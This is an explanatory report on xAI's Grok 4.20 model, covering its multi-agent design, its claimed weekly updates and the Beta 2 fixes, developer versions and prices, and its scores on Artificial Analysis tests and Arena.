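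Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages.

Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent scored above about 45%. If that holds for newer models, Grok 4.20's team would help most with questions that one agent usually gets wrong, and less or not at all with the everyday questions that users often ask a chatbot.

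A coordinator did seem to limit the spread of errors. An estimate based on the agents' token use found that mistakes spread 17.2 times as much as with one agent when team members worked separately and nobody checked their results, and 4.4 times as much with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's.

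Extra computing may explain some of the gains in financial analysis. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while a team with a coordinator took 27.7. The original study doesn't describe a firm limit on tokens per task.

Studies from 2026 are similarly mixed:

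- In *GISclaw* (2026), which tested the analysis of geographic data, one agent beat two with five of six models. The exception was a small coding model, which rose from 52.0% to 78.7% with a second agent.
- In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team scored 0.185 on a simulated shopping task and one agent scored 0.245, although the team made more calls to the model. The difference could be chance.
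- In *DrugCoding* (2026), on programming for drug discovery, teams averaged 97.35% and single agents 96.79%. Teams were ahead with four of seven models. The largest gain, from 92.16% to 98.40%, was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so teams don't only help weak models.
- In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), teams of smaller models averaged 89.1% on a navigation puzzle, where the larger GPT-5.4 scored 10.0%. But GPT-5.4 had only one attempt, without the repeated work that the teams could do.

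Review by other agents can help or hurt, even with the same model and the same team. *CUAWright* (2026) describes two computer tasks, each with a limit of 300 steps, in which one agent did the work and others reviewed it. In one task, a critic spotted a specific risk, the working agent changed its approach and the result improved. In the other, the reviewers kept sending the work back without getting it fixed, and the team used all 300 steps without submitting anything.

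## The weekly updates and Beta 2

When Musk announced the beta, he said that Grok 4.2 "is able to learn rapidly" and promised weekly improvements with release notes. On 18 March he said that major upgrades were still arriving every week, according to Basenor. Ten days later he posted that "Grok gets faster & smarter every week", as quoted in Basenor's *Grok Is Getting Faster and Smarter Every Week, Musk Says* (2026). He also predicted that by the end of the beta the model would be "about an order of magnitude smarter and faster than Grok 4", or roughly ten times.

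Outsiders can identify at most three new versions of Grok 4.20 in the two months between its launch and the beta of Grok 4.3. xAI seems to have listed the changes for only one of them, Beta 2.

### What "learn" could mean

If a user tells Grok that it gave the wrong opening date for a museum, Grok, like any chatbot, can use the correction for the rest of that conversation, because the correction is now part of the text it is working from. The next user will still get the wrong date. For the correction to last beyond that conversation, something outside it has to change.

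The most ambitious approach is for the model to adjust its own parameters during use, so that one user's correction changes the answers everyone else gets. Researchers call this online or continual learning. One risk is that a group of users could teach the model a false date as easily as a true one. It would also leave xAI without a fixed version to test.

Alternatively, xAI could collect many conversations and user ratings, train a new checkpoint on them, test it and replace the current model with it. The model would stay the same between updates. If xAI did this every week, users would see weekly improvement, although the model would learn in xAI's data centers and not while people were chatting.

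xAI could also leave the parameters alone and edit the system prompt or the tools, for example by telling the model to search the web before it gives opening dates. That can help users, but it stretches the meaning of "learn".

xAI's documents fit the second of these best. In the model card, xAI says it trained Grok 4.20 to refuse harmful requests on "a mix of synthetic and production data". Production data normally means records from a service in real use, so here it presumably includes conversations with Grok's users. xAI doesn't say whether they came from the Grok 4.20 beta or from earlier models, or how often it retrained. The card describes no continuous learning. It reports results for "the final deployed checkpoint", an odd phrase for a model whose parameters never stop changing.

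The developer documentation supports the same conclusion. In it, xAI warns that without search tools, Grok has no information about events after its training data ends. For Grok 4.20 that date is 1 September 2025, according to *xAI*, a listing from OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. This evidence is limited, because weekly training could improve the model's tone or its use of tools without adding any recent news.

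The claim of continuous learning comes from secondary sites. Basenor describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model every week from real-world usage, and calls it a first for Grok. xAI doesn't use that name in the model card or on its developer page for Grok 4.20. Basenor compares the process to the way Tesla improves its driving software with data its cars send back on unusual situations. That comparison describes periodic retraining, which would not need a new architecture.

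Musk probably meant that xAI had found a faster way to turn feedback into new checkpoints. Some of the weekly improvements may also have come from prompt and tool changes. Nobody outside the company can check this without the successive system prompts, which xAI has not published.

### The five changes in Beta 2

xAI released Beta 2 on 3 March, and the official Grok account listed five improvements in a post on X. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2* (2026) reproduces the list and explains each item, though the explanations are the shop's own.

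The first is better instruction following. A user might ask for a summary in exactly three sentences with no bullet points and get five sentences and a list. Models are especially prone to this when a request has many parts, because they can meet most of the conditions but miss one.

The second is less "capability hallucination", in which a model claims an ability it doesn't have.

The third concerns LaTeX, a system of typed codes for mathematical notation. For example, the model writes `\frac{1}{2}`, and the app displays one half as a fraction. If the model leaves out a bracket or the app doesn't recognize the code, the user sees the raw code instead.

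The fourth is about when Grok searches for images. Pictures help answer a question about what a pangolin looks like, for example, but not one about the boiling point of water. Grok had sometimes searched for images when they weren't needed and failed to search when they were.

The last is displaying several images in one reply. If a user asks to compare four roof styles and only three pictures load, they can't compare all four.

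These repairs would all be useful, but they fall far short of making the model ten times smarter. Some may not have involved changing the model. Programmers can fix missing images in the app, and they may be able to improve the image search by rewriting the tool's instructions. Better instruction following is more likely to need training, so Beta 2 probably had new parameters, but the list doesn't prove it.

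xAI gave no measurements for any of the five. In the model card it does credit Grok 4.20 with improved instruction following, but the comparison is with older Grok models, so it can't tell us what changed between the first beta and the second.

### Capability hallucination and invented facts

A capability hallucination occurs when a model claims to do something it can't. For example, a chatbot with no tool for sending reminders may tell a user that it has set one for nine the next morning. Basenor also uses the term for the opposite mistake, in which a model may say it can't look at a photograph when it can.

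This mistake is particularly easy for Grok 4.20 to make because its abilities depend on where it is running. According to xAI, the model itself produces only text. On grok.com and X, it also has tools that generate images and analyze videos posted on X. If it offers to draw a picture, it can do so in the Grok app but may not be able to in a developer's program that uses the same checkpoint.

Inventing a fact, such as the year of a treaty, is a different error from misstating the model's own abilities, such as promising a reminder it can't send. An accurate list of tools in the system prompt should prevent many false promises, but it won't correct the year of the treaty. For that, the model needs better knowledge, a search tool, or a stronger tendency to acknowledge uncertainty.

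Some reports of Beta 2 confused capability hallucination with hallucination in general. LatestLY explained it as generating "plausible but incorrect information". AIgazine came closer, writing of models that "confidently describe features they don't actually have". The confusion matters because xAI advertises Grok 4.20's low hallucination rate, and a reader could take Beta 2 as evidence for it. In its post, xAI claimed only an improvement in capability hallucination, which a test of factual recall would not detect.

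The four agents may help by reviewing each other's claims, as Basenor's article on Beta 2 suggests. But they had been part of Grok 4.20 since the launch, so they can't explain an improvement that arrived two weeks later.

### Counting the updates

The table lists the documented changes from the launch until developers got Grok 4.3.

| Date (2026) | Update | Days since previous entry |
|---|---|---|
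| 17 February | Beta opens | – |
| 18 February | Beta of the 16-agent Heavy version | 1 |
| 3 March | Beta 2 | 13 |
| 4 March | Custom agents start to reach users | 1 |
| 10 March | Developers get checkpoint 0309 | 6 |
| 7 April | Revised checkpoint, 0309 v2 | 28 |
| 17 April | Beta of Grok 4.3 | 10 |
| 30 April | Developers get Grok 4.3 | 13 |

On a weekly schedule, xAI would have released the first update by 24 February and eight updates before the Grok 4.3 beta began. Beta 2 came 14 days after the launch. Heavy came out in between, but so soon after the launch that xAI must have had it ready, and it does the same job with more agents.

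Custom agents were a new feature of the app, not a new version of the model. When xAI added them, it also cut the limit on custom instructions from 12,000 characters to 4,000, according to Basenor. The possible new versions of the model are Beta 2, 0309 and 0309 v2, or about one every three weeks. The rate may be even lower, because 0309 could be Beta 2 with minor adjustments.

The longest gap, four weeks, includes both of Musk's March posts about weekly progress. OpenRouter lists a Grok 4.20 without "beta" in its name as released on 31 March, during the gap. This may only be a new label, since xAI treats the names with and without "beta" as the same checkpoint.

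xAI may well have made other changes to the apps without announcing them. Basenor's *Grok 4.3 Beta Is Live* even says that xAI had historically shipped meaningful updates about twice a week. The documented record doesn't come close to that. Weekly improvement is therefore unproven, while the promise of release notes is easier to judge, and xAI doesn't appear to have kept it.

SpaceXSI's release notes for developers include only one entry for Grok 4.20, the launch notice of 10 March, which lists no changes. They omit Beta 2, which is understandable because developers didn't yet have the model. But they also omit 0309 v2 and Grok 4.3, which developers could use, while including smaller matters from those weeks, such as expiry dates for uploaded files. AIgazine reports that notes on new capabilities came out every week during the beta. xAI may have posted some on X that nobody collected, but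 the only list that is easy to find is the one for Beta 2, which has five items.

On 12 March, Musk promised a third beta with "many fixes and functionality gains" but gave no date, and no announcement of a Beta 3 seems to exist. Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026), from a technology site, counts two beta versions before what it calls the official release on 19 March. Musk promoted Grok 4.20 Heavy again that day, so the promised fixes may have been released then without the Beta 3 name. xAI may also have dropped the numbering.

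### From 0309 to 0309 v2

The change from 0309 to 0309 v2 is the least explained. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests and ranks AI models, dates v2 to 7 April in its listing *Grok 4.20 0309 v2*, but neither the listing nor xAI's release notes explain what changed. The revision apparently changed more than the name, since Artificial Analysis measured a lower hallucination rate for v2 than for the original.

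The developer page has no separate entry for v2. xAI lists one reasoning checkpoint, `grok-4.20-0309-reasoning`, and 15 aliases for it. One alias ends in "gv2", which might refer to the revision. The simplest explanation is that xAI replaced the original model and kept its name, but it may instead have kept the same parameters and changed how it ran the model.

The model card has the same date as v2, and xAI did not specify in it which version was "the final deployed checkpoint". The card's safety results may therefore not apply to the model that developers had used in March.

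### What silent changes do

An unannounced update can be a nuisance even when it improves the model on average. For example, if a developer's program reads the first line of each reply as a price, an update that makes the model begin with a friendly sentence will break it. The developer may then spend a day looking for a fault in their own code.

With weekly updates, a test score may describe a version of the model that has since been replaced, or a mix of two versions. If a model gets 70% of questions right before an update and 80% after it, a tester who asks half the questions before the update and half after will get a score of about 75%, which neither version would get on the full test. Comparisons with rival models based on that score would be unreliable, and nobody could repeat them.

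Developers usually protect themselves against model changes by using a fixed model name. xAI offers three kinds of name. A plain name, such as `grok-4.20`, points to the latest stable version, and a name ending in "latest" points to the newest version, stable or not. Both are aliases, which xAI can move from one checkpoint to another. A name with a date refers to one release, which xAI says "will not be updated". xAI recommends aliases for most users and dated names for work that demands consistency.

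The voice models are an example of how an alias moves to a new version. On 29 July, SpaceXSI gave developers a week's notice that `grok-voice-latest` would switch to Grok Voice 2.0. On 14 October, it announced Grok Voice 3.0 and said in the same entry that the alias already pointed to it.

Dated names have been less permanent than the rule suggests. Two of the 15 names for Grok 4.20 contain the date 0304, which appears to refer to an experimental version saved the day after Beta 2. Both now lead to 0309, so a developer who had chosen the earlier version for consistency would now get the later one.

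Retiring a model can bring a much bigger change. Since 15 May, xAI has answered requests for `grok-4-0709`, the dated name of the original Grok 4, with Grok 4.3 at its low reasoning setting. Developers get no error message, but they pay the new model's prices. A researcher who repeats a 2025 test of Grok 4 under that name would now be testing Grok 4.3.

App users have even less information. They choose "Grok 4.2" from a menu that shows no checkpoint date, and xAI can also change the system prompt behind it. A tester can at least record the date, save the full answers and ask some of the same questions again later. If the new answers are consistently different, something has probably changed, though the tester can't tell whether it was the model, the prompt or the tools.

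## The three developer versions and what they cost

On 10 March 2026, three weeks after the public beta opened, xAI let software developers connect their own programs to Grok 4.20. They could choose among a reasoning, a non-reasoning and a multi-agent version, all cheaper per token than Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. xAI has since cut the prices further and halved the amount of text the model can take in, without mentioning either change in its release notes.

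### What each version can do

All three versions accept text and images and return text. xAI accepts JPEG and PNG images of up to about 20 megabytes each and sets no limit on their number.

| | Reasoning | Non-reasoning | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to | Documents, long tasks with many tool calls | Customer support, sorting messages | Research that draws on many sources |
| Developer's own functions | Yes | Yes | No |
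| Chat Completions interface | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum requests per second | 37 | 30 | 9 |
| Maximum tokens per minute | 10 million | 10 million | 2.5 million |

Functions let the model use a developer's own software. An online shop, for example, might write one that looks up a customer's order. This function works like xAI's built-in tools, except that the shop's program does the lookup instead of xAI's server. All three versions can also return "structured outputs", in which the model fills in a form the developer designed. A developer who processes invoices could specify fixed fields for the supplier, date and amount, which other software can then read.

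The reasoning and non-reasoning versions cost the same per token, but the reasoning version's answers usually cost more because xAI bills the intermediate steps as output. If the model generates 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 300-token answer, the developer pays for 2,300 output tokens. The reasoning version scores higher on capability tests but is slower to begin answering. Artificial Analysis found that the reasoning version of 0309 v2, the April checkpoint, took 9.23 seconds to begin its answer, compared with 1.21 seconds for the non-reasoning version.

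Grok 4.20 doesn't support log probabilities, which show the probability a model gave each token it produced. Some developers use them to find low-confidence answers. If a program requests them from Grok 4.20, xAI ignores the request without returning an error message.

### Restrictions on the multi-agent version

The team of agents can't call a developer's own functions, but it can use xAI's built-in tools and remote MCP tools. Remote MCP tools run on an outside server and follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The shop could still give the agents access to its orders by putting the lookup on such a server.

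xAI's pages seem to disagree about this. Its guide to multi-agent mode rules out developers' functions, while xAI's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent Beta*, the reference page for the model, says "Function calling: Yes". The guide is probably right, because it explains which tools work and which don't. The reference pages look like a standard form that nobody has adjusted for each version. xAI's *Grok 4.20 (Non-Reasoning)*, for instance, lists reasoning as one of that version's capabilities.

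The multi-agent version also doesn't work with Chat Completions, an interface that OpenAI introduced and many other companies have adopted. Software written for Chat Completions can often switch to another company's model with very few changes. To use the multi-agent version, developers need xAI's own software kit or a newer interface called Responses, which may mean rewriting part of a program. The setting that limits output length has a different name there, and the old name produces an error.

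Developers receive only the leader's answer and tool calls, but they pay for every agent's tool calls and tokens, including the text each agent reads and the reasoning it generates.

### The context window

The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can work with at once, including the instructions, the conversation, any documents or search results, and the answer. Grok 4.20 launched with a window of 2 million tokens, which Artificial Analysis equates to about 3,000 A4 pages in 12-point Arial. Grok 4 had room for 256,000 tokens, according to the technology blog gu-log, or nearly 400 of those pages. xAI had already offered a 2-million-token window in Grok 4 Fast, an earlier budget model, as Willison noted in *Grok 4 Fast*.

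xAI now gives the window as 1 million tokens for all three versions, or about 1,500 pages. The reduction came by 13 July, when Tech Dev Notes' *Docs update (content restored to a previously published state)* (2026), part of a log of edits to xAI's documentation, recorded the smaller figure. It may have come with Grok 4.3, which has a window of the same size, but there is no firm evidence for an exact date.

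Several other companies still list 2 million tokens. Cloudflare and OpenRouter pass their customers' requests on to xAI, so their figures are probably out of date. Google Cloud runs the model on its own platform, so its figure could still be correct. A developer with a 2,000-page file would be safer testing it than relying on any of these numbers.

Once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, or about 300 pages, xAI doubles the price of every token in the request, including those below the threshold. At current prices, a prompt of 199,000 tokens costs about 25 cents and one of 201,000 costs about 50 cents, not counting the answer.

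### Prices and the spring cut

The table gives standard prices per million tokens for prompts below that threshold. Cached input is text that xAI's server has processed recently and can reuse, such as the earlier part of a conversation.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $3.00 | – | $15.00 |
| Grok 4 Fast | $0.20 | – | $0.50 |
| Grok 4.20, at launch | $2.00 | $0.20 | $6.00 |
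| Grok 4.20, since spring 2026 | $1.25 | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 |

At launch, Grok 4.20 cost a third less than Grok 4 for input and 60% less for output. It also used fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis spent $484 to run its Intelligence Index on the reasoning version, roughly 70% less than on Grok 4, according to gu-log. But Grok 4.20 was still far more expensive than xAI's budget models, with input priced at ten times Grok 4 Fast's and output at 12 times.

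The exact date of the next cut is unclear. *Public LLM API Prices*, a price tracker, found the launch prices still on xAI's site on 23 March, and sample requests published by Cloudflare show that the new prices applied by 1 May. Each sample includes the number of tokens and the cost, which xAI reports in units called ticks. The costs match the new prices exactly if a tick is one ten-billionth of a dollar, but no tick value makes them match the old prices.

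xAI probably cut Grok 4.20's prices on or around 30 April, when developers got Grok 4.3 at the same $1.25 and $2.50. In one of the Cloudflare samples, Grok summarizes that week's news about xAI and mentions price cuts of roughly 40% to 60% with Grok 4.3. That is close to the drop from Grok 4.20's launch prices, which was 37.5% for input and 58% for output, so Grok 4.20 probably kept its launch prices until then. A chatbot's summary is weak evidence, but it fits the other dates.

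xAI's price list, *Key Information*, gives the same prices for all three versions, and they were the same at launch too. Some sites have stated that multi-agent tokens cost $10 per million for input and $50 for output, but xAI's pages contradict this. Optimizely's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent Beta (0309)*, a catalog entry deactivated on 27 March, still shows $2 for input and $6 for output. A team's answer can easily cost several times as much as a single agent's because the team uses more tokens.

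### What a team of agents costs

Suppose a single agent reads 10,000 tokens and generates 3,000. At launch prices, the input cost 2 cents and the output 1.8 cents, for a total of 3.8 cents. If every agent in a team used that many tokens, the total would rise in proportion:

| Illustrative cost, before tool fees | One agent | Four agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch prices | 3.8 cents | 15.2 cents | 60.8 cents |
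| Current prices | 2 cents | 8 cents | 32 cents |

The same work would have cost 7.5 cents with a single Grok 4 agent. A team of four cost about twice that at launch, and now costs only slightly more than Grok 4 did.

Real agents won't all use the same number of tokens, and cached input lowers the bill, so Cloudflare's samples are a better guide to actual costs. All four requests below used the medium setting, which should mean four agents, and the figures are totals for the team.

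| Request | Input tokens (cached) | Output tokens | Web searches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the moon looks larger near the horizon, in two sentences | 3,682 (3,264) | 2,319 | 0 | 0.7 cents |
| The three laws of thermodynamics | 11,014 (8,448) | 3,159 | 0 | 1.3 cents |
| A dish for each of three days in Tokyo | 16,886 (11,648) | 6,443 | 0 | 2.5 cents |
| The week's news about xAI, in three bullet points | 98,165 (43,072) | 8,087 | 21 | 20.3 cents |

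For the moon question, 2,230 of the 2,319 output tokens were reasoning, which the developer paid for but never saw. Caching greatly reduced input costs. More than three-quarters of the input for the thermodynamics question was cached, probably because the agents share much of the same text. If that is typical, input costs rise more slowly than the number of agents.

The news request cost about 16 times as much as the thermodynamics question. Web searches cost $5 per 1,000, so the 21 searches came to 10.5 cents, more than half the bill. They also gave the agents much more to read. The response shows only the leader's five tool calls, so the sub-agents presumably made the other 16. A developer who counted only the visible calls would have expected a tool fee of 2.5 cents.

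Searching X can cost even more, because xAI now charges for each post a search returns, not for each search. At $5 per 1,000 posts, a search that returns 20 posts costs 10 cents, and four agents each running one such search would cost 40 cents. For remote MCP tools, xAI charges only for the tokens they use.

Developers can limit these costs by capping the output, although xAI doesn't say in its guide whether the cap covers the sub-agents' reasoning. Each response includes token and tool-call totals and the exact cost, which xAI added on 30 April. xAI gives a 20% discount on multi-agent tokens for requests submitted in batches, most of which it completes within 24 hours. Priority processing doubles the token price.

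### Where developers can get it

Developers could also use Grok 4.20 through several large cloud companies, without a separate xAI account. The companies offered different versions, with different limits.

According to its release notes, Oracle offered all three versions from 24 March, two weeks after xAI released them. Google Cloud added the non-reasoning version on 7 April and the reasoning version a week later, but it doesn't list the multi-agent version.

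Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has much tighter limits. Microsoft's *grok-4-20-reasoning* lists a context window of 262,000 tokens, about an eighth of the size at launch, and a limit of 8,192 tokens, or about 12 pages, per answer. A program that summarizes a 1,000-page file in one request could work on xAI's service but fail on Azure. Microsoft also warns that the model is less safe than others it offers, and requires customers to use its content filter.

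Cloudflare and OpenRouter both list the multi-agent version. OpenRouter's page has shown uptime of 61% and 72% for its two routes to the model, so anyone using it for a live service would need a backup. The page has also shown that customers paid an average of 71 to 74 cents per million input tokens at standard priority, well below the list price, with about 70% of their input cached.

xAI still had all three versions on its price list when it updated the page on 10 October. Artificial Analysis labels Grok 4.20 "deprecated", but this describes its own testing schedule: it now tests the model every 18 hours instead of every six and suggests Grok 4.3 as a replacement. xAI doesn't appear to have announced a retirement date.

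xAI now recommends Grok 4.7 for everything except audio, images and video. But Grok 4.7 costs as much per token as Grok 4.20 did at launch, apart from cached input, which costs more, and its context window is only 500,000 tokens. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 share the lowest prices and the largest window among the text models on the October list. For most developers who want those, Grok 4.3 is the obvious choice, since it is newer and costs the same. The exception is anyone who wants xAI's ready-made team of agents, which in late November still ran only on Grok 4.20.

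## How the model scored on capability tests

In March 2026, Grok 4.20 scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, nine points below the best models of the time. The index combines ten tests run by Artificial Analysis. It is the main evidence of the model's abilities because xAI's model card gives no accuracy scores. Admirers also cited user votes, a trading contest and a mathematical discovery, but these are weaker evidence of its general ability.

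### The ten tests

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same questions under the same conditions and generally counts only the first answer to each. Version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, in use from January to June 2026, had four equally weighted categories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. DeepLearning.AI's article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes what each test measures.

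The scores below are for checkpoint 0309, the March developer release. Most come from two catalogs, LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 Beta* and Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Non-reasoning)*, which both credit Artificial Analysis. The office-work score comes from gu-log's summary of the company's results.

| Category | Test | Task | Reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce documents, spreadsheets and other office work | 1,062 (Elo) | – |
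| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a phone customer fix a fault | 96.5% | 69.6% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Do computing tasks by typing commands | 40.9% | 22.0% |
| Coding | SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | 44.7% | 32.2% |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many fields | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 88.5% | 78.5% |
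| Science | CritPt | Solve unpublished physics problems | – | – |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without guessing | – | – |
| General | AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 82.9% | 47.8% |
| **Whole index** | | | **48.5** | **29.7** |

The customer-service test has 114 problems, in which another language model plays the customer. If the customer's mobile data has stopped working, for example, the model being tested succeeds only if the data works at the end. The 44 terminal tasks include setting up a web server and playing the text adventure Zork. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check.

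Office work has no single right answer, so a judge model compares two models' work on the same task and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If model A has rating Rₐ and model B has rating R_b, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − Rₐ)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a model rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time.

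### Where the nine-point gap came from

The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led in March with 57 points each, while Grok 4 had 42. Grok 4.20 was a clear improvement on xAI's earlier models, scoring nine points higher than Grok 4.1 Fast, but it was still well behind the leaders.

The customer service test can explain very little of the gap. It was part of the agents category, which made up a quarter of the index, so even a perfect score on it would have added less than one point to Grok 4.20's total. The model also had little to gain on the graduate science questions. It had far more room to improve on office work, coding and Humanity's Last Exam.

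Office work is the best-documented weakness. According to gu-log, Grok 4.20 scored 1,062, well below the leading models and about the same as Grok 4.1 Fast. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) reports that the next model, Grok 4.3, scored four points more on the index than 0309 v2, the April revision of Grok 4.20, and that its largest gain was in office work, where it rose from 1,179 to 1,500. Its instruction-following score didn't change, and a five-point gain in customer service can have added little more than one point to the total. Most of the improvement therefore came from office work and perhaps from tests that the announcement doesn't mention.

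Grok 4.20 scored 1,179, so it would be expected to win about 14% of comparisons with Grok 4.3 and about 3% of those with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 1,776.

But office work can't explain the whole gap. Grok 4.3 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on that test but was still four points behind it on the index. Gemini must have scored higher on other tests, most likely in coding and science.

Coding limited Grok 4.20's overall score. LLMBase gives it 42.2 for coding, which matches a weighted average that counts its Terminal-Bench Hard score (40.9) twice and its SciCode score (44.7) once. Coding therefore contributed about 10.5 of a possible 25 points to the total.

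### What reasoning added

Without reasoning, Grok 4.20 scored about 30 on the index. It lost only ten percentage points on the graduate science questions, where a model can often rely on what it learned in training. Its score fell from 59% to 18% on long documents and from 82.9% to 47.8% on instruction following.

The non-reasoning version failed about 30% of the simulated customer-support problems, while the reasoning version failed fewer than 4%. Google Cloud recommends the non-reasoning version for customer support. Developers may prefer this faster version for a shop that only needs to tell customers where their parcels are, but the reasoning version is probably worth the wait for faults that take several steps to diagnose.

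### Speed and the cost of testing

Artificial Analysis measured the reasoning version's output at 267 tokens a second in March, according to gu-log. That is about an A4 page every two and a half seconds once the answer begins. Its later figures for 0309 v2 are lower. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)* listed 118 tokens a second, above the median of 87 for comparable models, and by December the figure was 144. Speed also depends on xAI's servers and how busy they are, so v2 isn't necessarily slower by design.

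Running the whole index cost $395 with Grok 4.3 and $484 with Grok 4.20's March checkpoint. Because xAI had lowered its prices, Grok 4.3 was also about 20% cheaper to test than 0309 v2, even though it generated about 44% more output tokens.

### Why the score later fell to 26

The April revision scored 49 on the index, barely above the original's 48.5. Its office-work score was 117 points higher, but it did slightly worse on customer service (93%) and instruction following (81%). Both declines are small enough to be due to chance.

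By October, the same v2 checkpoint had a score of 26. The model had not got worse; Artificial Analysis had changed the tests.

| Model | Date (2026) | Index version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 0309 | March | 4.0 | 48 |
| Grok 4.20 0309 v2 | April | 4.0 | 49 |
| Grok 4.3 | April | 4.0 | 53 |
| Grok 4.3 | August | 4.1 series | 38 |
| Grok 4.6 | August | 4.1 series | 61 |
| Grok 4.20 0309 v2 | October | 4.3.2 or 5.0 | 26 (estimate) |

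Artificial Analysis (2026) later removed the three tests on which Grok 4.20 had done best. In June, it dropped IFBench because the test no longer separated the top models, and replaced the phone-support test with a harder one set in a bank. In September, it removed GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, for a similar reason. It also added AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Grok 4.20 had been weakest at shorter tasks of this kind.

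In July, Grok 4.5 had the top score on the banking test with just 33%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If a model scored 96.5% on the test it replaced and 30% on the banking test, the replacement alone would lower its overall score by about nine points at the banking test's June weight of 14%.

Other models' scores fell too. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 57 to 46 with the June changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August that Grok 4.6 had scored 61, 23 points more than Grok 4.3, which puts Grok 4.3 at 38, down from 53. VentureBeat reported that the move to version 4.0 in January had lowered the top scores of an earlier generation from 73 to 50 or below.

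Artificial Analysis calls the 26 an estimate, so it is less reliable than the earlier scores. The company's December listing no longer shows an index score for the model. Of the index's original ten tests, only AA-Omniscience remains, in an updated version, and harder versions have replaced three others. Because of such changes, Raschka's (2026) gallery of language models keeps scores from different versions of the index in separate fields.

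### How the latest Grok compares

Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, in line with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62). But by 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked xAI fourth among AI developers, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Grok 4.7 came out later that month. In the comparison SpaceXAI published at launch, Claude Fable 5.1 led on most tests, narrowly on AA-Briefcase (1,678 to 1,657) and widely on the current Terminal-Bench (57.9% to 38.0%). Grok 4.7 led on legal work (19.6% to 6.7%). The company chose which tests to show, so independent results would be better evidence.

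### Votes on Arena

On Arena, users see two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena fits a statistical model to the votes and gives each language model a score. The gap between two models' scores gives the expected share of wins for each, much as in the Elo formula. Arena's strengths are its large number of votes and its variety of real questions, though the votes reflect users' tastes as well as accuracy.

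Arena added the first Grok 4.20 beta to its text and search rankings on 25 February, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In that day's search ranking (Arena, 2026), an xAI model that AIgazine identifies as the Grok 4.20 beta was second with 1,225 points, plus or minus 8, from 4,687 votes. Arena put its plausible rank between second and fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 was first with 1,255 points, which means it would win about 54% of the votes in a direct comparison with Grok.

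Some accounts put Grok 4.20 first in Arena's search ranking and others put it second, depending on whether they used "style control", as AIgazine explained in another article. This setting adjusts for features such as length and formatting. With it on, Grok led with 1,231 to Claude's 1,219, though the margins of error overlapped. With it off, Grok was second. Second place is the fairer summary because Arena had left the adjustment off by default for search since August 2025, as style seemed to affect those votes differently.

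Arena also labeled the score preliminary. It often tests models anonymously before release, and it uses that label until a model has received enough votes after its launch.

The first beta ranked fourth for text on 8 April, according to MUFG, while the March reasoning version ranked seventh. This does not fit well with Musk's claim of weekly improvement, although models a few places apart may be nearly tied. The first beta also ranked two places above GPT-5.4, which had beaten the March checkpoint by nine points on the Intelligence Index, so the votes and the index evidently measure different things. Someone who wants a pleasant chatbot might give more weight to the votes, but they are little help in choosing a model to build spreadsheets.

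In May, Arena began counting votes from a new format, in which some ordinary chats turn into comparisons. It found that voters in this format favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases.

No Grok model was in the top ten on Arena's text leaderboard on 18 November, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a score of 1,526 (Arena, 2026).

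### The Alpha Arena trading contest

Alpha Arena, which is unrelated to Arena, is a trading contest run by Nof1, an AI research company. Nof1 wants to test models in real markets because they may have memorized the answers to fixed tests. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, which covers the first season, Nof1 asked whether a language model could trade systematically "with minimal guidance".

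Grok 4.20 took part in the next season, called 1.5, as an unnamed "mystery model". Eight models traded US stocks on their own, starting with $10,000 each, and the official season ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025, according to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student study that uses the contest's data. AIgazine reports a total of $320,000 for the eight models, so each seems to have had four $10,000 accounts with different rules.

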